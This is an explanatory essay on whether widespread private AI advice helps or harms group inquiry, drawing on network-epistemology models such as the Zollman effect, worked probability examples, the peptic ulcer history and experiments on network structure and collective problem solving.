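# Does widespread private AI advice help or harm collective inquiry?

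## The question and the ideas it rests on

Collective inquiry is a group's effort to find out what is true or what works. For most of history, people did this by asking one another and comparing results. Many now take the same questions to a private AI adviser, an AI system that one person consults in a conversation others do not see. This may leave each person better informed, but it could make the group either better or worse at finding the truth.

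Suppose ten doctors treat the same disease. They know the success rate of the old treatment well, but a new one might be better or worse. Each doctor gives her patients whichever treatment looks better to her. At first, the doctors share their patients' results at a monthly meeting and adjust their choices. Then each starts asking an AI adviser privately instead. If the published evidence slightly favours the old treatment, the AI recommends it to all ten doctors, and they all follow the advice. That is the right choice for each current patient, given the available evidence. But because none of the doctors now uses the new treatment, they won't produce the results that could show it to be better.

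The same switch could also save the new treatment. Suppose two doctors try it and, by chance, get bad results for a month. At the monthly meeting, all ten doctors would hear about those results and might abandon the treatment. If they no longer compared notes, the others wouldn't hear about them, and one or two doctors might keep using the treatment long enough to show that the bad month was due to chance. Which outcome occurs depends on what the adviser draws on, whether it gives everyone the same answer, and whether the doctors' own results reach anyone else.

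The setting is close to current practice. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes how 950,000 American clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% use them to get medical advice. Many consult the same product, as 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, the second most popular. These figures do not measure how many people have stopped asking a colleague or a friend, which is what would change the group.

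### Why good advice can leave a group worse off

The doctors can learn about the new treatment only by using it. Exploring means trying an option to find out how good it is, even when it looks second best, while exploiting means taking the option that looks best now. A doctor who explores takes a risk with her own patients, but what she learns is useful to every doctor who hears of it. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) describes the same imbalance on platforms whose users choose among products of unknown quality. The user who explores bears the full downside, while the benefit is spread over many later users. So people explore less than would be good for the group.

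People may not explore at all. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives a simple example in which people choose between two options in turn, each seeing everything that happened before. The first person picks the option with the higher expected payoff and learns what it pays. If that is more than people expect from the other option, everyone after picks the same one. The group then never tries the other option, which might have been better, even though nobody hid information or made a mistake.

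Giving people more information can even stop exploration that was already under way. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who have different estimates of the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then meet, hear both results and revise their estimates by the rules of probability.

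| Researcher | Estimate before | Treatment tried | Estimate after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Every estimate is now below one half, so all four work on the old treatment. That work gives them no evidence about the new treatment, so they never return to it, even though it is better. The chance of two such disappointments is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

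Each disappointing result multiplies D's odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Her own result alone would have brought her estimate from 0.66 down to about 0.56, and she would have run another round of tests. C's result, added to her own, made her stop. The meeting gave her a better-founded estimate, but the group was worse off because she had it. An AI adviser that passed both results to all four researchers would have done the same damage, whereas D would have kept testing if the adviser had known of neither. Zollman draws no general lesson from a toy case like this, and simulations are needed to find out how often such losses happen in larger groups.

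A related problem arises when people pass on their conclusions without their evidence. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of research on how social ties shape belief, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, after the three people before you have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your draw and theirs together contain at least as many reds as blues. You are right to say "red", but the people after you never learn about your two blue marbles, and if they reason as you did, they won't reveal theirs either. The whole line can therefore settle on the wrong colour, even though listening to others improves each person's guess.

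But an adviser can also get people to explore. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a recommendation platform can gather results from many past users and control what it discloses to the next one. The platform cannot force anyone to comply, but because it has information the user lacks, it can sometimes make a less familiar option worth trying. In the doctors' case, such an adviser might steer a few of the ten towards the new treatment while the question is still open. An adviser that gives all ten the best-supported answer steers them away from it.

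### Who learns from whom

A network is a set of people and the links along which they learn from one another. If two doctors are linked, each sees the other's results. Three patterns of links serve as reference points.

In a complete network, such as the monthly meeting, everyone is linked to everyone else. Ten doctors need 45 links for this. In a cycle, also called a ring, the doctors stand in a circle and each sees only the results of the two beside her, which takes ten links. Influence travels slowly around a cycle. One doctor's results may change what her neighbour tries, and the neighbour's new results then reach the next doctor. In a star, one doctor in the centre is linked to each of the others, who have no links among themselves. This takes only nine links, but all information passes through the central doctor, whose errors reach everybody.

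An AI adviser resembles the centre of a star network only if it learns from what its users find and passes it on. If it answers questions from a fixed store of knowledge, information flows only from the adviser to its users.

### Variety, agreement and camps

To explore, a group needs its members to try different things for a while. Transient diversity is variety in what members try or believe that lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of helping teams solve hard problems work by increasing transient diversity. These include stubborn individuals, garbled messages and sparse networks, which at first seem to have little in common and mostly look like defects.

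Transient diversity guards against premature consensus, which is agreement reached before the better option has been properly tested. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) cite the history of stomach ulcers. Scientists in the early twentieth century disagreed over whether acid or bacteria caused them. An influential 1954 study persuaded the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and researchers settled on acid. The study was flawed, but the consensus lasted until the work of Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s.

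Homogenization is a fall in the variety of beliefs, methods or outputs across a group. Fragmentation is a lasting split into camps that no longer learn from each other's evidence. At any one time, fragmentation can look like healthy diversity because there are many opinions, but in a fragmented group the camps still don't change their views after the evidence is in. Wu and O'Connor suggest the disagreement over hydroxychloroquine as a possible example, where one group believed it was a successful treatment for COVID and another did not. Homogenization and fragmentation can also occur together, when views within each camp become more alike but the camps remain as far apart as before.

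### Four yardsticks that can disagree

Judging whether AI advice "helps" or "harms" a group requires a measure. The most obvious is the accuracy of the final agreement, or whether the doctors end up using the better treatment. A second is speed, or how long they take to reach agreement. A third is the average quality of members' choices, or how good the treatments patients receive are, averaged over every doctor and every month along the way. The last is variety, or how many options the group is still considering at a given moment.

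Simple arithmetic shows how these can differ. Suppose each of the ten doctors treats ten patients a month, or 1,200 a year for the group, and the old treatment cures half the patients who receive it. One group uses only the old treatment. Another keeps five doctors on each treatment for a year, then moves all ten to whichever did better. The example ignores chance.

If the new treatment cures 60%, the divided group cures 660 patients in the first year and 720 in every year after that, while the uniform group cures 600 every year. If the new treatment cures 40%, the divided group cures 540 in the first year, 60 fewer than the uniform group, and its doctors only confirm what the uniform group had assumed. The two groups are level from then on. In both cases, the divided group is at least as accurate in the end but a year slower. Whether its average quality is higher depends on whether the new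 treatment is better, which no one knew at the start.

Wu and O'Connor use this point to argue against treating diversity as good in itself. Testing a poor option can do harm. In medicine, for example, it means some patients get a worse treatment. Mechanisms that preserve diversity also tend to delay agreement, and if they are too strong, the disagreement may never end. Zollman's simulations show a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. He declines to say which matters more, because that depends on the circumstances. A group facing an epidemic, for instance, may reasonably accept a higher risk of error to get an answer sooner.

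Unlike the other three yardsticks, variety is something a group has little reason to want for its own sake. Losing variety does no harm when the group converges on the truth. Hardly any doctor today, for example, tests the idea that cigarettes promote health. As Zollman notes in his survey, variety adds little even at the start on easy problems, because people are likely to find the answer on their own. So a finding that people who use AI have come to think or write more alike shows that the AI has harmed their inquiry only if the lost options included better ones, or if the group would have needed them to check its answer. Either condition is much harder to establish than the fall in variety.

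### What private AI advice changes

"People now ask an AI" bundles together four separate changes, which can occur in any combination and push a group in different directions.

- Fewer links: people who take their questions to an AI may ask each other less, so each person's results reach fewer others.
- One model advising everyone: when many people consult the same system, they tend to receive the same advice, including the same mistakes.
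- Advice tailored to each user: a system that fits its answers to the person asking may send people down usefully different paths, or may confirm what each of them already believed.
- Findings that no longer reach the public: a question settled in a private conversation leaves no forum post, published answer or remark at a meeting from which others could learn.

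## How sparse communication can protect a group from early agreement

Zollman ran a model by the economists Bala and Goyal thousands of times on a computer to find out how often groups lose a better treatment the way the four researchers did. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) asks when people who learn from their own and their neighbours' experience will all end up with the best option, in cases such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop.

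### The model

Each member of a group chooses again and again between two options. Option A, the old treatment, succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B, the new treatment, succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is a small number. The members don't know that. They think B's success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, and each has a belief, a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability she gives to the higher rate. A round then has four steps:

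1. Each member picks the option that looks better to her, which is B if her belief is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
2. She uses it n times and counts the successes.
3. She sees the counts of everyone she is linked to.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence.

Bala and Goyal made two important simplifying assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. Members never try the option that looks worse just to learn about it, and they draw no conclusions from what their neighbours choose. If a colleague drops B, a shrewder observer might guess that the colleague had heard bad news from someone else, but members of this group count only the results they see themselves.

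As with the four researchers, using A teaches nobody anything about B, so once every member's belief has fallen below 0.5, the group stays with A permanently. The group can't get stuck on B in the same way if B is worse, because the people using B keep producing results that eventually show it is worse. Zollman notes that the group always reaches the right answer in this case, and that the links affect only how long it takes.

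### How much bad luck it takes

Suppose a member sees s successes and f failures with B. If B is the better option, the probability of those results is proportional to (0.5 + e)^s × (0.5 − e)^f. If B is worse, the two rates change places. Bayes's rule multiplies her odds on B by the ratio of the two, which simplifies to:

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(s − f)

So only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. A record of 510 successes and 490 failures changes her belief exactly as much as 20 successes and no failures.

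Zollman set B's success rate at 0.501, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), which reran his simulations. That makes e equal to 0.001, and the fraction in the formula is 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. Each surplus failure therefore lowers the odds by about 0.4%. A doctor with a belief of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, must see 102 more failures than successes before her odds fall below even and she abandons B.

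How likely that is in a single round depends on how many people's results she sees. The table covers the case where each person uses B 1,000 times a round.

| People whose results she sees | Average surplus of successes | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 102 surplus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only herself) | 2 | 32 | 0.06% |
| 3 (a cycle) | 6 | 55 | 2.5% |
| 10 (a complete network of ten) | 20 | 100 | 11% |

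The doctor with the most information is the most likely to make the mistake. Ten people's results are slightly more likely than three people's to point the right way. Successes outnumber failures in about 58% of pools of ten and 54% of pools of three. But a larger pool is also stronger evidence, so she is right to let it change her belief more. As a result, a misleading pool of ten often overturns a belief of 0.6, while a misleading pool of three seldom does.

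In the complete network, all ten doctors see the same pool of results. If they all start at 0.6, the whole group drops B after the first round about one time in nine and never returns to it. In the cycle, each doctor sees a different pool, drawn from three doctors. For all ten to drop B at once, every pool must contain at least 102 surplus failures. Each doctor's results enter three pools, so the group would need at least 340 surplus failures, and the chance of that is below one in 6,000. A doctor in the cycle who drops B may still have a neighbour using it, whose later results can lead her to use B again.

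### What the simulations found

Members of real groups start with different beliefs. Zollman gave each member a random starting belief between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let each group run until everyone was using A or everyone's belief in B was above 0.9999. He ran each setting 10,000 times.

With e at 0.001 and n at 1,000, ten people in a complete network settle on B in about 89% of simulated runs, and ten people in a cycle do so in about 97%. Zollman's 2007 paper plots its success rates without printing the figures, and he warns against taking the absolute levels too seriously because they shift with the chosen payoffs. He does stand by the ordering, and the cycle did better than the complete network at every group size he tried. Rosenstock and colleagues use the term "Zollman effect" for the gain in a group's chance of settling on the better option when its members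 share results with fewer others. The effect appears only when the problem is hard enough, as it is here, where the two options are a tenth of a percentage point apart.

The 89% success rate can also be worked out on paper, which shows where the failures come from. In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so everyone's odds are multiplied by the same factor each round. The member who starts out most optimistic about B therefore stays the most optimistic, and the group abandons B exactly when she does. If B is better and her initial odds on it are k to 1, the chance that bad luck ever brings those odds down to even is about 1 in k. (The chance that failures ever get d ahead of successes is (0.499/0.501)^d, which by the update formula is about 1/k when d is the lead needed to bring her odds to even.) The highest of ten random beliefs is typically around 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1.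 Averaging 1/k over all the possible draws gives a failure rate of about 11%.

So a complete network of ten people has, in effect, one chance to keep the better option, which depends on one person's optimism, while a cycle has several. Bala and Goyal call two people locally independent if no one's results are visible to both of them. If one of them sees a run of bad results, the other doesn't see those same results. If each of several such people has some chance of staying with B for good, the chance that none of them does shrinks with every person added, like the chance of getting tails on every toss of a coin. A cycle of ten can include three locally independent people, but a complete network can include only one.

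One doctor who stays with B, the better treatment, is enough to bring the others to it, provided the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two people. Her neighbours keep seeing her results until they switch to B, and then their neighbours see theirs. Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected network everyone ends up with equally good options in the long run. Having few links is therefore very different from having none. If ten doctors shared nothing, at least one would very probably stay with B, but the others would never find out.

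### Is it the links or the person in the middle?

Bala and Goyal gave a more dramatic example, an infinite line of people who each see only their own results and those of the person on either side. If everyone starts out leaning towards B, the better option, the line is certain to settle on it. Bala and Goyal then added a "Royal Family" of five people whose results everybody sees. Each person tries B once a round. If all five royals fail in the first round, everyone sees those five failures and at most three successes nearby, so failures outnumber successes by at least two. When B succeeds 60% of the time, that is enough to put off anyone who started out less than about 69% confident that B is better. If everyone started below that level, there is about a 1% chance (0.4 to the fifth power) that the whole population drops B after one round, even though infinitely many people have just had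 a success with it.

The royals' prominence does not fully explain the worse results. An AI adviser that gathered and passed on all its users' results would be similarly prominent. Zollman tested the effect of prominence with a third network, the wheel, which is a cycle with one member linked to everyone. The wheel did worse than the cycle, as expected, but the complete network, where everyone is equally prominent, did worse still.

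He then simulated every possible network of three to six people. Among networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and lower density went with higher success. Clustering, the degree to which a person's neighbours are also linked to each other, made things somewhat worse too. How unequally the links were spread had no relation to success. In this model, then, breaking up the centre of a network would do little good if the members went on to share everything with each other directly. (The result says nothing about a centre that makes errors of its own, because nobody in the model garbles or misreports a result.)

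Zollman also compared what happened during the runs in the complete network of six and in the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round with B, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still using B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. The last user there had heard everyone else's bad results as well as her own, so her belief was already closer to one half and a small disappointment could make her stop using B.

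Philosophers of science had already worried about this kind of loss. Philip Kitcher proposed using rewards to prevent it. If the credit for being first is large enough, some scientists will work on a theory they think is probably wrong, so the group keeps investigating more than one theory. Zollman points out that the group in his cycle does this for a while even though every scientist works on the theory they believe is best, because they have seen different evidence and disagree about which theory that is.

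It is still uncomfortable that a group can do better because its members know less. The lecture slides *Communication and Diversity* (2014) suggest that part of the apparent conflict comes from using two standards. We judge each doctor by whether she responds sensibly to the evidence she has, and the group by whether it ends up with the right treatment. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other.

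### The price in time

The links that spread bad luck also spread good results, so doctors in the complete network become confident in B sooner. Once all ten doctors are using B, each doctor in the complete network sees an average surplus of 20 successes a round, compared with 6 in the cycle. Moving a belief from one half to 0.9999 takes a surplus of about 2,300. At the average rate, that is 115 rounds in the complete network and 384 in the cycle, not counting the time B takes to spread around the cycle.

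In the simulations, complete networks got faster as they grew because every new member added to the common pool, while cycles got slower because information had further to travel. Among the six-member networks, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest were complete or nearly complete. Among the most reliable networks, a small gain in reliability sometimes took much more time.

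In the model, the delay harms patients very little because the treatments differ by only one patient in a thousand. The difference is that small because the problem had to be hard enough for the effect to show.

### Stubbornness as a second source of variety

In the 2007 model, doctors know treatment A's success rate exactly and consider only two possible rates for B. Zollman's 2010 version drops both restrictions. Each doctor starts with an opinion about each treatment's success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A beta distribution represents that opinion as a curve showing how plausible she finds each possible rate, and two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. They work like a record of imaginary past cases, with α successes and β failures, so her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). *Communication and Diversity* gives her updated estimate after n real cases with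 s successes as (α + s)/(α + β + n).

The larger a doctor's α and β are, the more stubborn she is. Suppose two doctors expect a treatment to work 75% of the time, and both then see it succeed in 500 cases out of 1,000. The one who started with α = 3 and β = 1 lowers her estimate to 50.1%, while the one who started with α = 3,000 and β = 1,000 lowers hers only to 70%.

A group can still get stuck on the worse option even when it judges that option correctly. Suppose everyone correctly believes that A works 75% of the time and wrongly believes that B works 25% of the time, when its true rate is 80%. Using A keeps confirming what they think about A, and they have no reason to try B.

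When initial opinions were weak, the cycle again did best and the complete network worst, as in 2007. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Zollman drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so that a single round of real results would outweigh them, and stopped the simulation after 10,000 rounds. The repeated result makes the 2007 finding more credible by showing that it did not depend on everyone understanding one option perfectly.

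Zollman then made the members of seven-member groups more stubborn by raising the upper limit for α and β from a few units into the thousands. Little changed up to a limit of 1,000. At around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did about equally well. Beyond that, the order reversed, and the complete network became by far the best of the three.

Stubborn doctors don't drop a treatment after one bad month, even if many colleagues report the same bad month. This helps the complete network avoid agreeing too early, and its large pool of results eventually moves even people with strong opinions. In the cycle, each stubborn doctor sees few results and gives them little weight, so many of these groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Either few links or strong opinions can keep the options open long enough to test them, but the two together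 can delay agreement long after that. Zollman therefore argued for transient diversity rather than for diversity as such.

It also means that the best density of links depends on the group. Cutting links protects open-minded people from a hasty decision, but it deprives people who are already set in their views of contact that might have changed their minds.

### The ulcer story and its problems

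Zollman built the 2010 paper around the history of peptic ulcers, which Wu and O'Connor later used too. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers goes back to 1875, and several researchers had seen bacteria in the stomachs of animals and people before 1900. The rival idea, that excess acid causes ulcers, gained support when antacids relieved the symptoms. In the influential 1954 study, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria under a microscope. His colleague Barry Marshall later swallowed a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with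 antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

On Zollman's reading, everyone acted reasonably. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, and doctors who believed it were following the evidence. The problem was that the study reached everyone, and everyone was open-minded enough to accept it. If its results had spread less widely, or if the bacterial theory had had a few stubborn defenders, someone might have kept working on the theory and found the answer decades earlier. With both limited communication and stubborn defenders, he adds, the debate might still be going on.

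The history may not support this story. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched for the bacterial theory in English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, before Palmer's study could have influenced anyone. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid", but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Research in other languages might look different, and the database they used covers the 1940s thinly. Still, so few researchers were pursuing the bacterial theory that Palmer's study is unlikely to have ended work on it.

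They list other reasons for the theory's decline. Earlier researchers had blamed particular bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. An operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion worked well. During and after the Second World War, many doctors came to see ulcers as a disease of stress. The bacteria under test did not cause ulcers, so the failed replications were correct rather than unlucky. Moving Zollman's account back a few decades and putting those replications in Palmer's place would therefore not rescue it.

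Radomski and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to find a replacement case, in which scientists took up the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They argue that when a good theory is in trouble, scientists usually split into camps and keep arguing, and rarely abandon it outright. Without such a case, the simulations show that sharing results widely can mislead a group of sensible people and how it would happen, but they are not evidence that it has happened in science.

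The ulcer case also points to scrutiny of methods, which Zollman's model leaves out. Members of his groups can count each other's successes and failures, but they can't ask how a colleague got them. Freedberg and Barron warned in 1940 that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. A widely shared result is more likely to reach someone who might notice what is wrong with it, while in a sparse network the one person who knows about stains may never hear of the study.

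## When sparse communication helps and when it only slows learning

Zollman thought the cycle would beat the complete network at any setting of his model. Rosenstock and colleagues tested many more settings than he had, varying the better treatment's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the group size from 4 to 100, and the number of patients each doctor treats per round from one to several thousand. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. Over most of that range, the Zollman effect disappeared and the cycle was only slower.

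### How the effect disappears

With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the cycle settles on B, the better treatment, about eight percentage points more often than the complete network when B succeeds 50.1% of the time. This advantage falls to under two points when B succeeds 51% of the time, and there is none from 52.5% upwards. The advantage also shrinks as doctors treat more patients per round. In a group of 100 doctors, with B again succeeding 50.1% of the time, the complete network settles on B in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. But the cycle takes 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

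The update formula shows why sparse communication stops helping when problems are easier. The table gives the chance that a doctor with a belief of 0.6 drops B after one round if everyone whose results she sees is using B.

| People whose results she sees | B succeeds 50.1% of the time | B succeeds 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only herself) | 0.06% | 16% |
| 3 (a cycle) | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 (a complete network of ten) | 11% | 1.7% |

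At 51%, each result is stronger evidence, so a doctor will stop trying B after seeing 11 more failures than successes, instead of 102. That makes a doctor with few sources easier to mislead. But ten people's results now contain 200 more successes than failures on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the pooled results rarely mislead her. At 52.5%, the chance that they do is below one in a million, so the complete network makes almost no errors that the cycle could prevent.

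The gap between the treatments, e, and the number of patients per round, n, affect learning almost entirely through the product ne². A colleague's round adds about 8ne² on average to the logarithm of a doctor's odds on B, with a variance of about 16ne². Making the gap ten times as large and testing a hundredth as many patients therefore leaves the problem nearly unchanged.

In Zollman's original runs, choosing the better treatment cures only one more patient in a thousand, so eight extra percentage points of reliability are worth about 8 cures per 100,000 patients. But ne² is about the same when the treatments are three percentage points apart and doctors reconsider after every patient, and the gain is then worth thirty times as much. The effect requires weak evidence and people who react to it quickly, but it can still occur when the choice has larger consequences.

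Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the success of large groups to the amount of data they gather, but the random starting beliefs seem to explain most of it. The calculation that gave a failure rate of 11% for a complete network of ten gives about 1/(N − 1) for one of N people, or 1% for a hundred, which is close to the 0.88% in the simulations. Large groups do well because they almost always include an enthusiast. If all hundred doctors started at 0.6, they would abandon B after a single round about one time in six, more often than ten such doctors would.

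### What has held up

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network outperforming the cycle in this model. But they consider cutting links an odd remedy, because it restricts the flow of data where good data are scarce. They would prefer that members keep testing both options, or require stronger evidence before dropping one. They also doubt that we know enough about real research communities to say which fall within the small range where fewer links help.

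The value of transient diversity has held up better. It appeared in all the models examined, including one by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) in which eight people usually choose the option with the best past results but sometimes try the other at random. People in the cycle earned more than those in the complete network when they experimented 5% of the time, but less when they experimented 35% of the time. People who experiment that often already create enough variety on their own, so extra links mostly give them more information.

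In his 2025 survey, Zollman cites Rosenstock and colleagues' result and reports that variety helps on difficult problems in two families of models. In one, people choose between a few uncertain options, as the doctors do. In the other, they search a landscape where each location is a possible answer and its height is the answer's quality. If the landscape is smooth, it has a single peak, and anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach it. A rugged landscape has several peaks, so a person who improves her answer step by step can get stuck on a low one. A group does better there if its members start climbing in different places.

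The survey gives no general answer to whether more connections are good. If people only need to combine equally reliable opinions they already hold, the complete network is among the best in standard models. It is also the fastest at spreading a good idea that someone has already found. The case for fewer links is strongest when people still have to find the evidence.

The delay that fewer links cause is easier to predict than the benefit. In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated scientists searching a landscape with a broad hump, representing a good answer, and a narrow spike, representing a slightly better one. They measured difficulty as the chance that climbing uphill from the best of a set of random first guesses would miss the top of the spike. The time a group took to agree rose roughly with the network's average path length, which is the number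 of links on the shortest route between two people, averaged over all pairs. But neither path length nor clustering predicted whether anyone found the spike.

### Experiments with people

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers and showed them their own scores and their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, members of a group tended to converge on similar answers even though a different answer was equally good. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. *Learning along with others* (2013), which covers a series of such experiments and simulations, also describes a systematic relation between how hard a search is and which network suits it best.

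Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in 2012. Groups of sixteen people searched a hidden two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a point, learned its payoff and saw what three neighbours had picked and earned. The experiment used eight networks, with average path lengths from 2.20 to 3.87, and groups in networks with shorter paths earned more.

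He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of those games. The average payoff was 4.65 points lower for each additional step of average path length, or about 8 points lower in the network with the longest average path than in the one with the shortest. If path length made no difference, a slope this steep would turn up about 1% of the time if each game is treated as a separate observation, but about 8% of the time if each of the only eight networks is.

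Mason and Watts gave everyone in this experiment exactly three neighbours and varied how quickly information could spread through the network. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when people stop talking to some of their colleagues.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, did vary the number of contacts. They divided 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six initial ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which each unlocked a new ingredient and started separate paths, A and B. Each path led to better ingredients, but after the third step, a player could go further only by combining the third-level ingredients from both paths.

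In half the groups, each player saw what the other five tried in each of the 72 trials. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players saw only their partner's attempts. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
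| The third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. But players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed one path. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and then stopped improving. Starting on the other path would have meant accepting worse scores for a while. In the partly connected groups, different pairs often followed different paths, and the visits let them combine what they had found. All seven groups that discovered both ingredients combined them.

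Derex and Boyd designed the task so that a group needed both paths, which favours groups that split up. They also made learning from others effortless. In real life, as they point out, small isolated groups may lose skills or invent more slowly, so some intermediate level of contact is probably best. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives a possible example from outside the laboratory. BaYaka hunter-gatherers live in separate camps with occasional exchange between them. They use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in the study knew all of them. That fits the idea, but there is no similar population with more contact to compare them with.

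Slower networks also did better on a task closer to professional work. In every trial of a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups whose networks spread information slowly found better solutions than groups whose networks spread it fast.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zollman lists Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, although their main result was the opposite. The studies' findings do conflict, probably partly because the studies differ in several ways.

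Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the structure of the problem. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any point to any other, so one lucky guess could move a group off a mediocre peak. In the remedy task, players could get the best ingredients only after completing the earlier steps. Both problems count as rugged, but early agreement closed off the better answers only in the remedy task.

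The experiments also measured success differently. A group earns more over 15 rounds if it finds something good early, whereas the comparison of third-level ingredients doesn't account for how long the group took. If Derex and Boyd had stopped after 30 trials and counted points, they would have reported that full connection was better.

How people copy also matters. A simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) had found that networks that spread information faster did worse in the long run. Mason and Watts expected to see the same in people but did not, and they attributed this to people copying each other only partially and inexactly. In the games that He and colleagues reanalysed, people chose a point at or near one of their neighbours' previous choices 54% of the time. Enough variety remained that spreading information faster did little harm. Players started about 43 squares apart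 on average, on a grid of roughly 100 by 100, and were still about 10 apart in the final round.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in simulations of ten networks by changing only how people copied one another. According to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, well-connected networks did better when members adopted the most common solution they saw, and less connected ones did better when members copied the best performer. This is likely because everyone who can see the best performer switches to the same solution at once, whereas a new solution can't become the most common one until several people adopt it. People who follow the majority are therefore slow to change, and more links help good solutions reach them.

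The remedy players adopted any improvement, which is close to copying the best performer, and they did better with fewer links. That fits, but two experiments that differ in so many ways can't confirm it. People outside simulations also rarely stick to one rule. Zollman cites research in which people changed how they imitated each other as a search went on.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates people who can copy each other's solutions or, when their skills differ, work together to find solutions that neither would have found alone. Sparse networks did better than dense ones when people mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. A group in a dense network could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

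The speed of a network's links makes little difference if the group has no variety to begin with. He and colleagues had groups of sixteen copies of one language model play the map game. Without instructions on where to begin, the models chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and the shape of the network had no detectable effect. Adding one sentence telling them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Once the models started in different places, shorter paths through the network helped them too.

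### Can more information hurt ideal reasoners?

Zollman's doctors go wrong because they stop producing evidence about B. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing more can also hurt groups in which all the evidence already exists. In its simulation, 100 people try to settle a yes-or-no question. Each starts with one piece of evidence that is right 59% of the time on average, so a sizeable minority begin on the wrong side. People then meet in pairs and share their best evidence for each side, in proportion to how strongly they believe it.

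When people shared a lot, their beliefs came closest to the truth if they met at random and ended up furthest from it if they mostly met those who already agreed with them. In the second case, the group split into two camps, as people who had started out wrong swapped genuine but unrepresentative evidence and grew more confident. When people could share only a little, the results fell in between, whoever they met. Even in the worst case, talking usually left the group somewhat better informed than at the start.

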